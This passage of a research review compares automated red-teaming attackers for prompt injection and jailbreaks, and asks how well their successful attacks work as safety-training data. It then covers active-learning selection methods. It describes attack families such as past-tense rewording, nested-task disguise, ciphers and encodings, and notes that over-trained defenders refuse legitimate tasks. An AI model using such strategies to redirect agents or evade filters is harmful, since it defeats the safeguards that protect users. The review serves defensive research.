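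The dictionary can also help score attacks that were not used to build it. The program finds the five primitives that best match the new attack, and a language model grades from 1 to 5 how completely those primitives explain the way the attack redirects the agent. He and colleagues rescale the grade from 0 to 1 and call it the Explainability Score. A high score means the red team has already used the new attack's strategies. The grading is strict about partial matches, so an attack with half its components covered gets at most 0.25.

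He and colleagues built a series of dictionaries from each red team's successful attacks, adding those from another 25 training steps each time, and scored ChatInject attacks against each dictionary. If a red team were still finding relevant strategies, the scores should have kept rising. RL-Hammer's scores levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on the Llama model. PISmith's scores stopped improving or gradually fell after the first two dictionaries.

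The plateau fits the explanation, but the downward drift shows a problem with the measure. Attacks never leave the collection, so the number of strategies in it cannot fall. He and colleagues suggest that repeated strategies may have displaced rarer ones when the algorithm chose its 32 primitives. The score therefore depends on how common a strategy is as well as whether it is present. That may help predict what a model will learn, but it is not the same as coverage. The researchers had not checked the grader against human judgements, and they measured coverage against only one of the three test attacks. They do not conclude that poor coverage was the only cause of the gap in robustness.

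### Rewarding new strategies

He and colleagues then built an attacker, PIPETTE-Red, that earns a reward for finding new strategies as well as for succeeding. For an attack a and the current dictionary D, the extra reward is

coverage reward = success × (1 − Explainability Score of a under D)

Success is 1 if the agent carries out the malicious task and 0 otherwise, so the attacker gains nothing from strange text that doesn't work. A successful attack that the dictionary already explains earns almost no extra reward. The program rebuilds the dictionary every 25 steps, adding the strategies of successful attacks that scored below 0.5 and keeping the old ones. This stops the attacker from collecting the reward repeatedly for one discovery, or collecting it again by returning to a strategy it had dropped. The coverage reward has half the weight of the reward for success.

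PIPETTE-Red had the highest success rate of the three attackers and also produced the most robust agents. It succeeded on 70.54% of the assignments on Qwen3-4B, with 8,299 working attacks, and 41.07% on the Llama model, with 2,112. The Qwen3-4B agents trained on those attacks failed on 8 of the 40 test pairs after reinforcement learning and 1 after fine-tuning. The Llama agents failed on 4 and 2, respectively. Across the four settings, agents trained on PIPETTE-Red's data failed on 15 of 160 test pairs, compared with 33 for RL-Hammer's data and 43 for PISmith's. PIPETTE-Red's dictionaries also explained ChatInject better, with scores of about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on the Llama model.

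A high success rate is therefore compatible with good training data. The Llama results alone could even suggest that success rate predicts training value, because the attacker with a clear lead in success rate also had a clear lead in training value. The Qwen3-4B results are more informative. PISmith and PIPETTE-Red broke nearly the same number of the 560 assignments (385 and 395), but after reinforcement learning their agents failed on 19 and 8 test pairs, respectively. The difference is 27.5 points, with an interval of about 8 to 47 and a p-value of 0.02 from Fisher's test. This comparison is better evidence than the one between PISmith and RL-Hammer that success rate leaves out something important.

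It is harder to tell whether coverage is the missing factor, because PIPETTE-Red differed from the other attackers in more than its reward. At each step, it made six attempts on each of 12 task pairs, while PISmith made 16 attempts on each of four pairs and RL-Hammer made 32 on each of four. Over 250 steps, PIPETTE-Red could therefore return to each task pair about three times as often, which may have helped both its success rate and its variety. He and colleagues also gave it some initial training on AgentDojo's weaker built-in attacks, so it began with a small repertoire. They excluded those attacks from the test, but the other two attackers, which ran from their published code, had no such training.

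PIPETTE-Red's training set was also larger, but the difference in size may matter less than it appears. The team's own method for training defenders draws 12 tasks at each of 200 steps. A quarter of those tasks contain no attack, which leaves about 1,800 that do. If the simpler reinforcement-learning runs followed a similar schedule, they would have used only part of even the smallest of the three Qwen3-4B sets.

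The earlier paper comes closer to isolating the reward's effect. He et al. ran RL-Hammer with and without a similar coverage reward, divided each run into 50-step phases, and trained a fresh defender on the attacks from each phase. From the first phase to the last, ChatInject's success rate against these defenders rose from 20% to 25% without the reward and fell from 50% to 20% with it. The trend supports using the reward, but the run with the reward started with a much worse defender and ended with one only five percentage points better. Repeated runs with the same starting point and sampling would be a more convincing test. *AutoPI* (2026) already recommends that red teams optimise for coverage when their attacks are meant for training.

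### The cost in ordinary tasks

He and colleagues measured side effects by giving each agent 97 AgentDojo tasks with no attack in them and recording its benign utility, the share it completed. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Model and training method | Before training | After RL-Hammer's data | After PISmith's data | After PIPETTE-Red's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 60 | 53 | 59 | 58 |
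| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 60 | 48 | 52 | 57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 39 | 29 | 25 | 34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning | 39 | 15 | 16 | 29 |

Every agent in the table completed fewer tasks after training, with losses ranging from 1 to 24 tasks. The premise that repairs do little harm elsewhere therefore held for some agents and failed badly for others. Fine-tuning the Llama model on RL-Hammer's attacks cut its completed tasks from 39 (40.21%) to 15 (15.46%). That agent failed only 6 of the 40 attack tests, but an agent that struggles to finish the user's task may also struggle to finish the attacker's.

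The same problem complicates the main result. After reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B, the agent trained on PISmith's attacks completed 59 ordinary tasks and the one trained on RL-Hammer's completed 53. RL-Hammer's data may have made its agent more cautious, leading it to refuse some legitimate work as well as some attacks. If so, part of the gap between 19 failures and 11 reflects a different balance between safety and usefulness. But a difference of six tasks out of 97 could easily be chance, and caution doesn't explain the other results. The PIPETTE-Red agent completed 58 tasks and failed only 8 attack tests. Under fine-tuning, PISmith's data produced a slightly better Qwen3-4B agent than RL-Hammer's on both measures.

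Reinforcement learning preserved more utility than fine-tuning in all six comparisons. He and colleagues attribute this to the lack of feedback in fine-tuning, which may leave an agent inclined to stop whenever it meets text that sounds like an instruction. Under the same training method, PIPETTE-Red's attacks also left the agent with more utility than RL-Hammer's in all four settings and more than PISmith's in three.

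The researchers' own training method, PIPETTE-Blue, removed the loss. It trains the agent to check for redirection in what it has just read, and to confirm that each planned action serves the user's request. It also gives feedback on individual tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces one at a time. The developer knows which text is the injection during training, so the program can calculate how likely each token would be if the agent had been told to ignore that text, and how likely if it had been told to obey. The token reward is

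log [ P(token | told to ignore the injection) / P(token | told to obey it) ]

Training reinforces tokens that suit the user's task and discourages tokens that suit the attacker's, even when the attempt as a whole fails. After training on PIPETTE-Red's attacks, the Qwen3-4B agent completed 63 ordinary tasks and the Llama agent completed 40, both slightly more than before.

He and colleagues removed parts of this method to measure their effects on Qwen3-4B. When the model was trained with only a reward for the final outcome, ChatInject succeeded 3.57% of the time and the agent completed 58 ordinary tasks. Adding the reasoning checks changed those figures to 2.38% and 59, and then adding the token reward changed them to 1.43% and 63. ChatInject had succeeded against the undefended model 46.19% of the time, so training on the new attacks with a simple outcome reward had already produced most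 of the security gain. The gain in ordinary tasks came mainly from the token reward, which added only four.

The complete system also worked on larger models. Genetic search broke the undefended Qwen3.6-27B on 70% of the 40 pairs and the hardened version on 5%. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI already trained against injected instructions, the rate fell from 92.5% to 10%. Both models kept nearly all their benign utility. Under attack by genetic search, the hardened Qwen3.6-27B completed 90% of user tasks, compared with 97.5% for the undefended version. The complete system changed both the attacks and the training method, so these results do not show how much of the improvement came from better data.

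He and colleagues compared the three sets of training data only on the two small models. RL-Hammer and PISmith may be unable to supply such data for the strongest models. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that neither attacker finds a single successful injection against frontier models, which leaves the developer with no attacks to train on.

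## Repeated successes and coverage of distinct weaknesses

An attacker rewarded only for success tends to repeat itself, as PISmith may have done. Reinforcement learning raises the average reward of the prompts an attacker writes, and that average is highest when the attacker writes its best prompt every time. If one prompt succeeds 95% of the time and another 90%, choosing the second lowers the attacker's expected reward by five percentage points, even when it exposes a weakness the first misses.

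Most training methods also penalise the attacker for drifting away from the language model it started as, which preserves some variety. Yun and colleagues give the ideal result of training with this penalty. The attacker would write prompt x with probability

p(x) ∝ p₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β)

where p₀(x) is the starting model's probability of writing x, r(x) is the expected reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write the two prompts above. With β at 0.1, the trained attacker would write the better one about 1.6 times as often as the other. With β at 0.01, it would write it about 148 times as often.

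Real attackers tend to be more repetitive than this, because they learn only from the prompts they try. When a prompt succeeds early, the attacker becomes more likely to try it again and has fewer chances to find others. Researchers call the result mode collapse. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) add in *Stable-GFlowNet* that unstable rewards speed it up.

*Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports an extreme case. The researchers trained several attackers against Gemma-2b-it, a small open model from Google. The attacker trained with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, succeeded with 98.45% of its prompts, but the prompts were almost identical. On ten other models, these prompts worked 90.81% of the time on one and never on the other nine. The loss of variety was much smaller in *Training a General Purpose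 Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), where training raised an attacker's average success rate from 33.89% to 85%, and its successful attacks were only slightly less varied than those of an untrained model.

### What another copy teaches

In supervised fine-tuning, the loss on an example is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the right response. If we treat the response as a single choice, the pressure to change the model is proportional to 1 − p. This is 0.5 for an attack that the model refuses half the time, but 0.01 once the model refuses it 99% of the time, so another copy of the attack then pushes the model only a fiftieth as hard. GRPO also stops training the model on an attack once the model resists it in every attempt.

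Reworded copies of an attack are more useful as training data than exact copies. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) trained a filter that checks prompts before a chatbot sees them, using one example of each of six jailbreak strategies. About 12% of later attacks got through when they filled the training set by repeating those examples, compared with about 1.3% when they filled a set of the same size with generated variants that applied each strategy to other harmful requests. A red team that repeats a strategy in new words therefore still adds useful data. But another model can easily generate those variants once it has the first example, and they don't reveal a second strategy.

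### Retraining the victim so that old attacks stop paying

Active Attacks, a method by Yun and colleagues, deals with repetition by periodically pausing the attacker's training and fine-tuning the victim model to refuse every successful prompt collected so far. Prompts that used to earn almost the full reward then earn almost nothing, so the attacker has to find different ones. The attacker starts afresh each round, but the collection of prompts keeps growing. After the final round, the researchers train one last attacker to imitate the prompts from all rounds. In their tests, prompt variety levelled off after about five rounds, and the extra fine-tuning added about 6% to the training time.

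The researchers compared Active Attacks with five other ways of writing attacks. The simplest showed a language model five harmful prompts and asked for another. The second fine-tuned the model to imitate such prompts. The third and fourth used reinforcement-learning algorithms, REINFORCE and the more stable PPO, to maximise reward, with a bonus for novelty added to PPO. The last was a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which learns to write each prompt with probability proportional to its reward instead of searching for the best one. Active Attacks used the same GFlowNet training, but against a victim model that changed during training.

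Each method supplied 1,024 prompts, and the researchers used the same fine-tuning to teach four small models to refuse them. They then attacked every trained model with prompts from all six methods. The defence rate is the share of those prompts that drew no harmful reply, according to a classifier. The success rates below are calculated from the untrained models' defence rates.

| Source of the training prompts | Success against untrained models | Average defence rate after training |
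|---|---|---|
| Sampling from five examples | 1.9% | 52.32% |
| Imitating harmful prompts | 1.6% | 55.78% |
| REINFORCE | 92.2% | 81.48% |
| PPO with a novelty bonus | 81.5% | 82.86% |
| GFlowNet | 96.6% | 91.00% |
| GFlowNet with Active Attacks | 88.8% | 99.71% |

Success rate is clearly somewhat informative here, since the two methods that almost never succeeded produced the weakest defences. Among the four trained attackers, though, the one with the third-highest success rate produced the best defence, and REINFORCE produced the worst despite succeeding more often than PPO or Active Attacks.

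Because the test attacks come from the methods being compared, the averages include each model's results on prompts from the attacker it trained on, and a third of the test consists of prompts that hardly ever worked on any model. Comparing the methods against each other's attacks avoids both problems. Models trained on Active Attacks' prompts blocked 99.76% of the plain GFlowNet's prompts, while models trained on the plain GFlowNet's prompts blocked 71.86% of those from Active Attacks. Active Attacks also supplied the best training data against the remaining methods' prompts, except for PPO's, where PPO's own data did slightly better (100% blocked, compared with 99.28%).

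That makes the ranking fairly convincing, but the 99.71% figure is weak evidence of how these models would handle human attackers or established jailbreaks. All six methods started from the same small language model, and the same classifier defined success throughout. The experiment also can't separate the effect of variety from that of difficulty, because prompts from the later rounds had beaten a partly defended model and so were harder as well as different.

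The researchers then took the prompts written against one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and used them to train nine others. The table gives the defence rates.

| Model trained | Sampling from examples | REINFORCE | PPO with novelty | GFlowNet | Active Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.97% | 66.50% | 67.87% | 64.65% | 97.49% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.37% | 71.78% | 73.05% | 61.91% | 97.95% |
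| Qwen2.5-32B | 80.08% | 69.63% | 68.16% | 71.00% | 97.59% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.27% | 45.21% | 46.78% | 56.15% | 98.86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.45% | 70.70% | 85.64% | 99.71% | 99.32% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 71.78% | 66.60% | 64.26% | 70.51% | 99.28% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 84.57% | 83.40% | 83.11% | 85.84% | 98.31% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 88.38% | 89.65% | 89.55% | 91.02% | 99.19% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.87% | 90.92% | 90.82% | 88.67% | 99.35% |

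Prompts from REINFORCE and prompts sampled from examples were probably about equally useful for safety training, even though REINFORCE had succeeded on about 90% of its attempts against the original model and sampling on about 1%. The average defence rates across the nine models were 73% with REINFORCE's prompts and 75% with the sampled ones. REINFORCE's prompts left a weaker defence on six of the nine models. For Llama-3.2-3B, the rates were 45.21% and 51.27%, but that gap is weak evidence of a difference because the standard deviations across three runs were about 20 points.

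### Comparisons that change only the attack data

Lee and colleagues, whose GFlowNet attacker Yun and colleagues built on, ran a similar test on Gemma-2b-it. They took 1,024 prompts from each of six methods, had the model write refusals, and fine-tuned a separate copy on each set. REINFORCE's attacks succeeded 98.45% of the time, their own method's 85.16%, sampling from examples 18.31%, and PPO with a novelty bonus 0%. The model fine-tuned on their own method's prompts best resisted prompts from the other trained attackers, and none of the other five models could withstand their method's prompts. The attacker with the highest success rate therefore did not supply the best data. PPO failed in the opposite way, producing varied prompts that never worked.

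Their method also shows how an attacker can explore widely and still succeed often. A GFlowNet on its own explored widely but succeeded only 11.57% of the time. The researchers kept every prompt from its training that passed a threshold for harmfulness and natural wording, then trained a fresh attacker to imitate all of them equally. This second stage took about two hours and raised the success rate to 85.16%.

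In *TRIDENT*, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) built three training sets that differed only in how the same harmful requests were disguised. In the first, every request was in the past tense, which can make a model treat it as a historical question. The second used ReNeLLM, which paraphrases a request and places it inside another task. The third mixed six kinds of disguise, including these two. They trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B on each set and ran seven tests, counting an attack as successful only if a judge gave the reply the worst score for harm. The average success rate, calculated from their results, was 37% before training, 24% after past-tense training, 20% after ReNeLLM training and 10% after training on the mixture.

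The mixture even protected better against past-tense attacks than the past-tense set did, with 3% succeeding instead of 12%. But Wu and colleagues also selected the mixture for success, adding a disguised request only if the disguise had already worked against Llama-3.1-8B. Against the chat version of that model, the mixture succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 9% for ReNeLLM and 8% for the past tense. The sets rank in the same order by attack success and by defence, so the experiment supports success as a predictor of training value just as well as it supports variety.

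Comparing equal numbers of successes avoids that problem. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,000 successful prompts from each of four automated red-teaming methods and trained Qwen3-1.7B on each set using the same procedure. The trained models responded safely to between 81% and 86% of requests in HarmBench and between 87% and 94% in StrongReject, another test of harmful requests. The set from the paper's own method led to the most safe responses on both tests and the fewest needless refusals, 9% compared with 13% to 19% for the others. Successes from different sources are therefore not equally useful for training, though the differences in safety are modest.

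The same work also contains evidence that pursuing success is useful, as long as something else prevents repetition. The ARES attacker builds each prompt from a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic. After a success, it becomes more likely to pick those components and others from the same categories. Data from this version led to safe responses on 95% of HarmBench, compared with 88% for a version that picked every component equally often. A limit on the weight of any one component keeps the attacker from relying on just one, and the researchers found that stronger reinforcement increased the risk of collapse.

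*CHASE* (2026) kept its training procedure fixed but replaced its attacker's prompts with ones from PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly revises a jailbreak. The resulting model resisted PAIR well but did much worse against attacks that work differently. The mean reduction in attack success was 28.6%, compared with 43.2% for the original data. *CHASE* presents this as evidence that its own attacker matters and that varied data alone would not be enough. The comparison can't show that, because PAIR's prompts all come from one family of attacks and so are not varied. It does support the narrower claim that training on one family protects poorly against others.

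*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives some indirect support. It tested 17 jailbreak attacks on nine models, then added eight external defences, mostly filters. The most successful attack before the defences were added, LAA, searches for effective changes to a hand-written jailbreak prompt. Its average success rate fell from 87% to 0% with the defences, and one small filter, Prompt-Guard, was enough to stop it. PAIR and TAP, which don't start from a known jailbreak, fell from about 65% to 16% and 19%. DrAttack, which hides a request behind harmless-looking synonyms, still succeeded 36% of the time.

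Chu and colleagues attribute the difference to variety, since prompts built from the same seeds look alike and are easy to recognise. The filter's familiarity with an attack must matter too. Writing a request in Base64, a standard text encoding, is about as repetitive as an attack can be, yet Prompt-Guard didn't reduce its 16% success rate at all. These tests are of filters, not safety training, so they suggest only that a developer would need few examples of LAA to learn its pattern.

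### Measuring variety

Judging coverage requires telling whether two attacks are different, and the common measures can disagree badly. The easiest to calculate is word overlap. Self-BLEU, for example, measures how many short word sequences each attack shares with the rest of the set. An attacker can lower the score just by rewording one strategy.

When Wu and colleagues reduced the variety of wording in their own data, the average success rate of later attacks rose from 12% to 19%, so wording matters. But word overlap isn't a reliable way to rank datasets. They trained the same model on 3,000 requests from each of several datasets, and wrote the responses for four of them with the same procedure. Among those four, AART had the most word overlap, with a self-BLEU of 0.13, and WildChat had the least, with 0.04. Yet later attacks succeeded about 12% of the time against the model trained on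 AART and 17% against the one trained on WildChat, although one of the seven tests drew partly on AART.

Embedding distance compares meanings instead of words. If a and b are the vectors for two attacks, the distance between them is

d(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The usual diversity score is the average embedding distance over all pairs of prompts. Yun and colleagues found that a set of prompts could score well and still concentrate on one kind of harm. For instance, six sample prompts from their plain GFlowNet attacker all asked how to find out where someone lives or is. Embeddings reflect a prompt's subject, so changing the victim or setting can look like a change of strategy.

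Yun and colleagues therefore sorted prompts into categories of harm and calculated the average distance between category labels. Two prompts score 0 if they share a category and 1 if they don't, so the average is

1 − Σ pᵢ²

where pᵢ is the share of prompts in category i. This is the chance that two prompts picked at random come from different categories. It rises only from 0.90 to 0.99 when the number of equally common categories goes from ten to a hundred. A bigger problem is that a category of harm isn't a weakness. An attacker could fill all eleven of the classifier's categories with the same role-play trick, or find eleven separate tricks for writing malware and fill one.

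If someone can sort attacks by strategy, better measures are available. *DACE* (2026) tracks the share of its predefined strategy categories that contain at least one successful attack, along with the entropy of the strategies. Entropy measures how evenly the attacks are spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The effective number of strategies, 2^H, is the number of equally common strategies that would have the same entropy H.

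Suppose two attackers, X and Y, each produce 100 successes covering ten strategies. X uses one strategy 91 times and the other nine once each. Y uses each strategy ten times.

| Measure | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Strategies found | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that two random successes use different strategies | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| Effective number of strategies | 1.6 | 10 |
| Strategies expected in a random 10 successes | 1.9 | 6.7 |
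| Estimated chance that the next success is new | 9% | 0% |

The two sets are equal by a plain count, but the effective number shows that X's data is close to a single strategy. If training needs ten examples to close a weakness, as in the earlier example of Team A and Team B, X's set would close one weakness and Y's would close ten. However, the effective number gives little weight to rare strategies, so X's nine unusual finds raise it only from 1 to 1.6, even if one of them is the most dangerous in the collection.

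The fourth row comes from rarefaction, a method that ecologists use to compare the number of species in samples of different sizes. A larger set of attacks will usually contain more strategies just because it is larger, so a fair comparison asks how many would appear in random subsets of equal size. If strategy i appears Nᵢ times among N successes, the expected number in a random n of them is

E(n) = Σ [ 1 − C(N − Nᵢ, n) / C(N, n) ]

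where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from N. Plotting E(n) for every n gives a rarefaction curve. A curve that is still climbing at the right-hand end means that the attacker was still finding new strategies when it stopped.

The last row puts a number on that. The Good–Turing estimate, which grew out of Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking, gives the chance that the next success uses an unseen strategy as

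f₁ / N

where f₁ is the number of strategies that have appeared exactly once. This is also the slope of the rarefaction curve at its last step. X has nine such strategies in 100 successes, so the estimate is 9%. Y has none. A developer choosing a training set today should prefer Y's, but one deciding which attacker to keep running has a reason to choose X.

Y's 0% means that Y is unlikely to find new weaknesses by continuing as before, but the model may still have others. The estimate also assumes that each success is an independent draw from an attacker that stays the same, which isn't true while the attacker is learning. Judge errors can inflate it, because a failed attack wrongly marked as a success will often look like a new strategy. Most of all, the estimate depends on how finely someone sorts the attacks. If every rewording counts as a new strategy, the estimated chance that the next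 success is new will approach 100% even for an attacker that only rewords one attack.

### When a few examples are enough

Some experiments seem to show that coverage hardly matters. Peng and colleagues' filter was trained on just one example of each jailbreak strategy, plus the generated variants. It cut the success of those strategies by a factor of more than 240, and of modified versions by a factor of more than 15. Some modifications were substantial. For example, the filter was trained on requests written in a Caesar cipher or as ASCII codes and then tested on requests in Morse code.

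This result supports using few examples of each attack strategy. The filter still needed an example of each of the six strategies, and the test didn't include one it had never seen. The result also dates from 2024 and comes from training a filter to recognise attacks, which may be easier than training a model to behave well under them.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, went further and used only one example. They started with models that already refused harmful requests and damaged them by fine-tuning on 100 harmful answers. This raised the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B complied with from 1.5% to 95.5%. They then trained it for ten passes on one refusal to a question about bypassing security checks, and the share fell to 0%. For Mistral-7B, the share rose from 23.6% to 98.5%, then fell to 16.4%. Further examples improved safety little and reduced performance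 on ordinary tasks.

To explain this, Zhang and colleagues compared the training gradients of different refusals. Most of each gradient lay in a few directions, and the main directions for a single general refusal overlapped heavily with those for a set of 256, with scores of 0.75 to 0.94 out of 1. Training on different refusals therefore moved the model in nearly the same direction, so training on one could have most of the effect of training on the set.

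The choice of example still mattered. On Llama-2-7B, general refusals cut the success rate from 95.2% to between 0% and 0.3%, while a refusal about malware left it at 16.4% and one about personalised financial advice at 15.2%. The tests also used undisguised harmful requests. Restoring a habit of refusing such requests may not help a model that fails because it doesn't recognise a harmful request in code or inside a story.

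A narrow set seems to generalise when many failures have one cause and the model already has the behaviour that would fix them. Zhang and colleagues' damaged models fit that description well, since safety training had already taught them to refuse and the harmful fine-tuning had suppressed that behaviour. The narrow sets in Wu and colleagues' experiments generalised less well. Training on only two of 14 categories of harm gave slightly better protection in those two and worse protection in the others. Past-tense training did not reduce the success of harmful requests disguised with a persona, which succeeded 44% of the time before training and 49% after it.

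## Hard examples and informative examples in active learning

A developer with thousands of successful attacks has to decide which ones to write careful responses for and include in the training set. Active learning, a branch of machine learning, deals with a similar choice. Labels are often expensive, as when a doctor has to read every scan, so developers train a model on a few labelled examples, use it to choose more from a large unlabelled pool, pay someone to label those, and train again.

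The simplest way to choose examples is uncertainty sampling, which takes those for which the model's predicted labels are least certain. A common measure of uncertainty is entropy, used above to measure how evenly attacks are spread over strategies. For a yes-or-no label, entropy is 1 bit when the model gives each answer a probability of 0.5, and falls to 0 as the probability of either answer approaches 1.

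A model can be uncertain about an example because it has seen too few similar ones, in which case a label will help. It can also be uncertain because the answer is unpredictable however much data it has, for instance when a photograph is blurred or careful reviewers interpret a rule differently. Uncertainty sampling doesn't distinguish between these cases, so it can use much of the labelling budget on noise.

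### Disagreement between plausible models

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, proposed a score that subtracts the noise:

score(x) = H[y | x, D] − average over θ of H[y | x, θ]

Here H is entropy, x is the example, y is its unknown label, D is the data so far, and θ is any version of the model that is plausible given D. The first term is the total uncertainty about the label. The second is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the developer knew which version was right. The difference is the mutual information between the label and the model, which measures how much the developer would learn from the label about which version is right. The score is high when each version makes a confident prediction but the predictions disagree, so Houlsby and colleagues named it Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement,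 or BALD.

Suppose a developer has two equally plausible versions of a classifier that predicts whether a reviewer will count a chatbot's reply to a prompt as a failure.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability, version 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Failure probability, version 2 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Average probability | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Total uncertainty | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average uncertainty within a version | 1 bit | 0.29 bits |
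| Score | 0 bits | 0.71 bits |

Uncertainty sampling rates prompts A and B equally. But the developer learns nothing about which version is right from the reviewer's verdict on prompt A, because both versions give each possible verdict a 50% chance. After seeing the verdict on prompt B, the developer can be almost certain which version is right.

Choosing examples by total uncertainty performed poorly in a test where Houlsby and colleagues placed a block of noisy points on the boundary between two classes. It did as well as BALD on many of their real datasets, and they took this as a sign that those datasets contained little noise. The difference between the two methods therefore matters most where labels are unreliable.

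BALD scores one example at a time, and *BatchBALD* (2019) points out that later users took the highest-scoring examples as a batch. That counts repeated information twice. Two reworded copies of prompt B would score a total of 1.43 bits, but if both versions gave both copies the same probabilities, the two verdicts together would supply only 0.88 bits. As with Shapley values, the highest-scoring examples can therefore be redundant as a set.

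### Information about the predictions that matter

Some information about a model has no bearing on anything the developer cares about. The two classifiers might disagree sharply about prompts in an invented cipher that nobody will ever use. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme case. The goal is to predict a curve for inputs between 0 and 1, but the measurements are taken at M, 2M, 3M and so on up to M². As M grows, the measurements provide unlimited information about the model as a whole, but their information about the curve between 0 and 1 shrinks toward zero.

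Their alternative, the expected predictive information gain (EPIG), starts from a description of the inputs the model will face. If x* is a random input of that kind and y* is its label,

EPIG(x) = average of { H[y* | x*] − H[y* | x*, x, y] }

This is how much labelling x is expected to reduce uncertainty about y*. In the example above, suppose x* is a prompt that users will send. If the two classifiers disagree about x* exactly as they do about prompt B, labelling B gives 0.55 bits of information about y*. If they agree about x*, labelling B gives 0 bits. B's BALD score is 0.71 in both cases.

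Bickford Smith and colleagues compared BALD and EPIG on artificial data, using a pool of 100,000 examples. BALD did much worse than random choice, and it got worse as the pool grew, because a larger pool contains more strange inputs. EPIG avoided this problem. Its advantage over BALD was especially clear in a test on handwritten digits, where the task was to tell 1s from 7s but the pool held all ten digits.

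To use EPIG, a red team would have to forecast the attacks it expects after release. Attackers can deliberately deviate from that forecast, and the score is less reliable when the forecast is wrong.

### Hard examples that a model cannot learn

*Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested eight active learning methods, including uncertainty sampling and BALD, on visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about a picture. The tests used five models and four datasets. The methods gave little or no improvement over choosing examples at random, and some did worse.

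The researchers traced the failure to questions the models could not learn to answer. In VQA-2, a dataset of about 400,000 training questions, these made up 25–30% of the pool. Many required reading text in the picture, which the models had no means of doing, and others required outside knowledge, such as what a symbol on a car's hood stands for. The active learning methods chose many of these questions early and turned to easier ones only as the hard ones ran out.

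Each kind of method selected these examples for a different reason. Uncertainty sampling selected them because the model had low confidence in its answers, and BALD selected them because the model's answers also varied. Methods designed for variety selected them because they looked unlike the examples already chosen. A red team that rewards new strategies could run into the same problem, since an attack can be new because it exposes a weakness or because the task is flawed.

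When Karamcheti and colleagues removed half the pool, mostly unlearnable questions, active learning became two to three times as efficient as random choice. Removing a smaller share helped less. They had to train on the whole labelled pool to find out which questions to remove, so the result explains why active learning failed but doesn't give developers a practical way to avoid the problem.

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, had already used a model's behaviour during training to separate useful difficulty from noise. They trained RoBERTa-large, a language model, on four text datasets and recorded the probability it gave to each example's correct label after each pass through the data. With E passes and probability pₑ after pass e, they calculated

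confidence = μ = (1/E) Σ pₑ

variability = √[ (1/E) Σ (pₑ − μ)² ]

They called an example hard to learn if its confidence and variability were both low, and ambiguous if its variability was high. They trained new models on a third of each dataset, chosen in different ways, and tested them on data from a different source. The table gives the models' accuracy.

| Training data | All of it | Random third | Hardest third | Most ambiguous third |
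|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 86.0% | 85.6% | 87.2% | 87.6% |
| SNLI | 61.8% | 60.4% | 62.0% | 63.5% |
| MultiNLI | 65.0% | 64.6% | 65.3% | 66.9% |
| QNLI | 81.7% | 78.3% | 83.3% | 83.9% |

Training on the hardest third of the examples worked better than training on a random third every time, and even beat training on the full dataset. These results support using difficulty as a guide to training value, although ambiguous examples worked slightly better still. Small amounts of ambiguous examples weren't enough by themselves, however. A model trained on only the most ambiguous 17% of WinoGrande did no better than guessing, and replacing a tenth of those examples with easy ones fixed the problem.

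Selecting difficult examples probably worked here because the datasets were fairly clean. A simple detector based on confidence flagged 31 of about 40,000 WinoGrande examples and 15,000 of about 500,000 SNLI examples as likely errors. The researchers relabelled a sample without seeing the original labels. In WinoGrande, 67% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or had no clear answer, compared with 13% of the others. In SNLI, the figures were 76% and 4%. Errors were therefore concentrated among the hardest examples, but there were too few to spoil the training set.

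### Subtracting the loss that training cannot remove

Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, measured what happens when errors are more common. At each step of training, they drew a large batch of labelled images and trained on only a tenth of it. One rule took the images with the highest loss, meaning those the model currently got most wrong. Their own rule, RHO-LOSS, took the images with the highest

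reducible loss = L[y | x; D] − L[y | x; D_ho]

The first term is the loss of the model being trained. The second is the loss of a small helper model trained on separate "holdout" data, D_ho. If the helper also does badly on an image, the label is probably wrong, unclear or peculiar to that image, and training on the image is unlikely to help with others.

The experiments used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, with and without deliberately wrong labels. The table gives the final accuracy.

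| Dataset | Highest loss | No selection | RHO-LOSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 87% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 with 10% label noise | 28% | 85% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42% | 54% | 61% |
| CIFAR-100 with 10% label noise | 4% | 50% | 60% |

Training on the hardest images beat training without selection on the original CIFAR-10, but did very badly when a tenth of the labels were scrambled. A wrongly labelled image keeps a high loss until the model memorises it. The method kept only the tenth of each batch with the highest loss, so mislabelled images could make up nearly all of what it selected. RHO-LOSS performed almost as well with the scrambled labels as without them. On Clothing-1M, a million clothing images from the web with many natural labelling errors, it matched ordinary training in about one-eighteenth of the steps, on average across several kinds of network.

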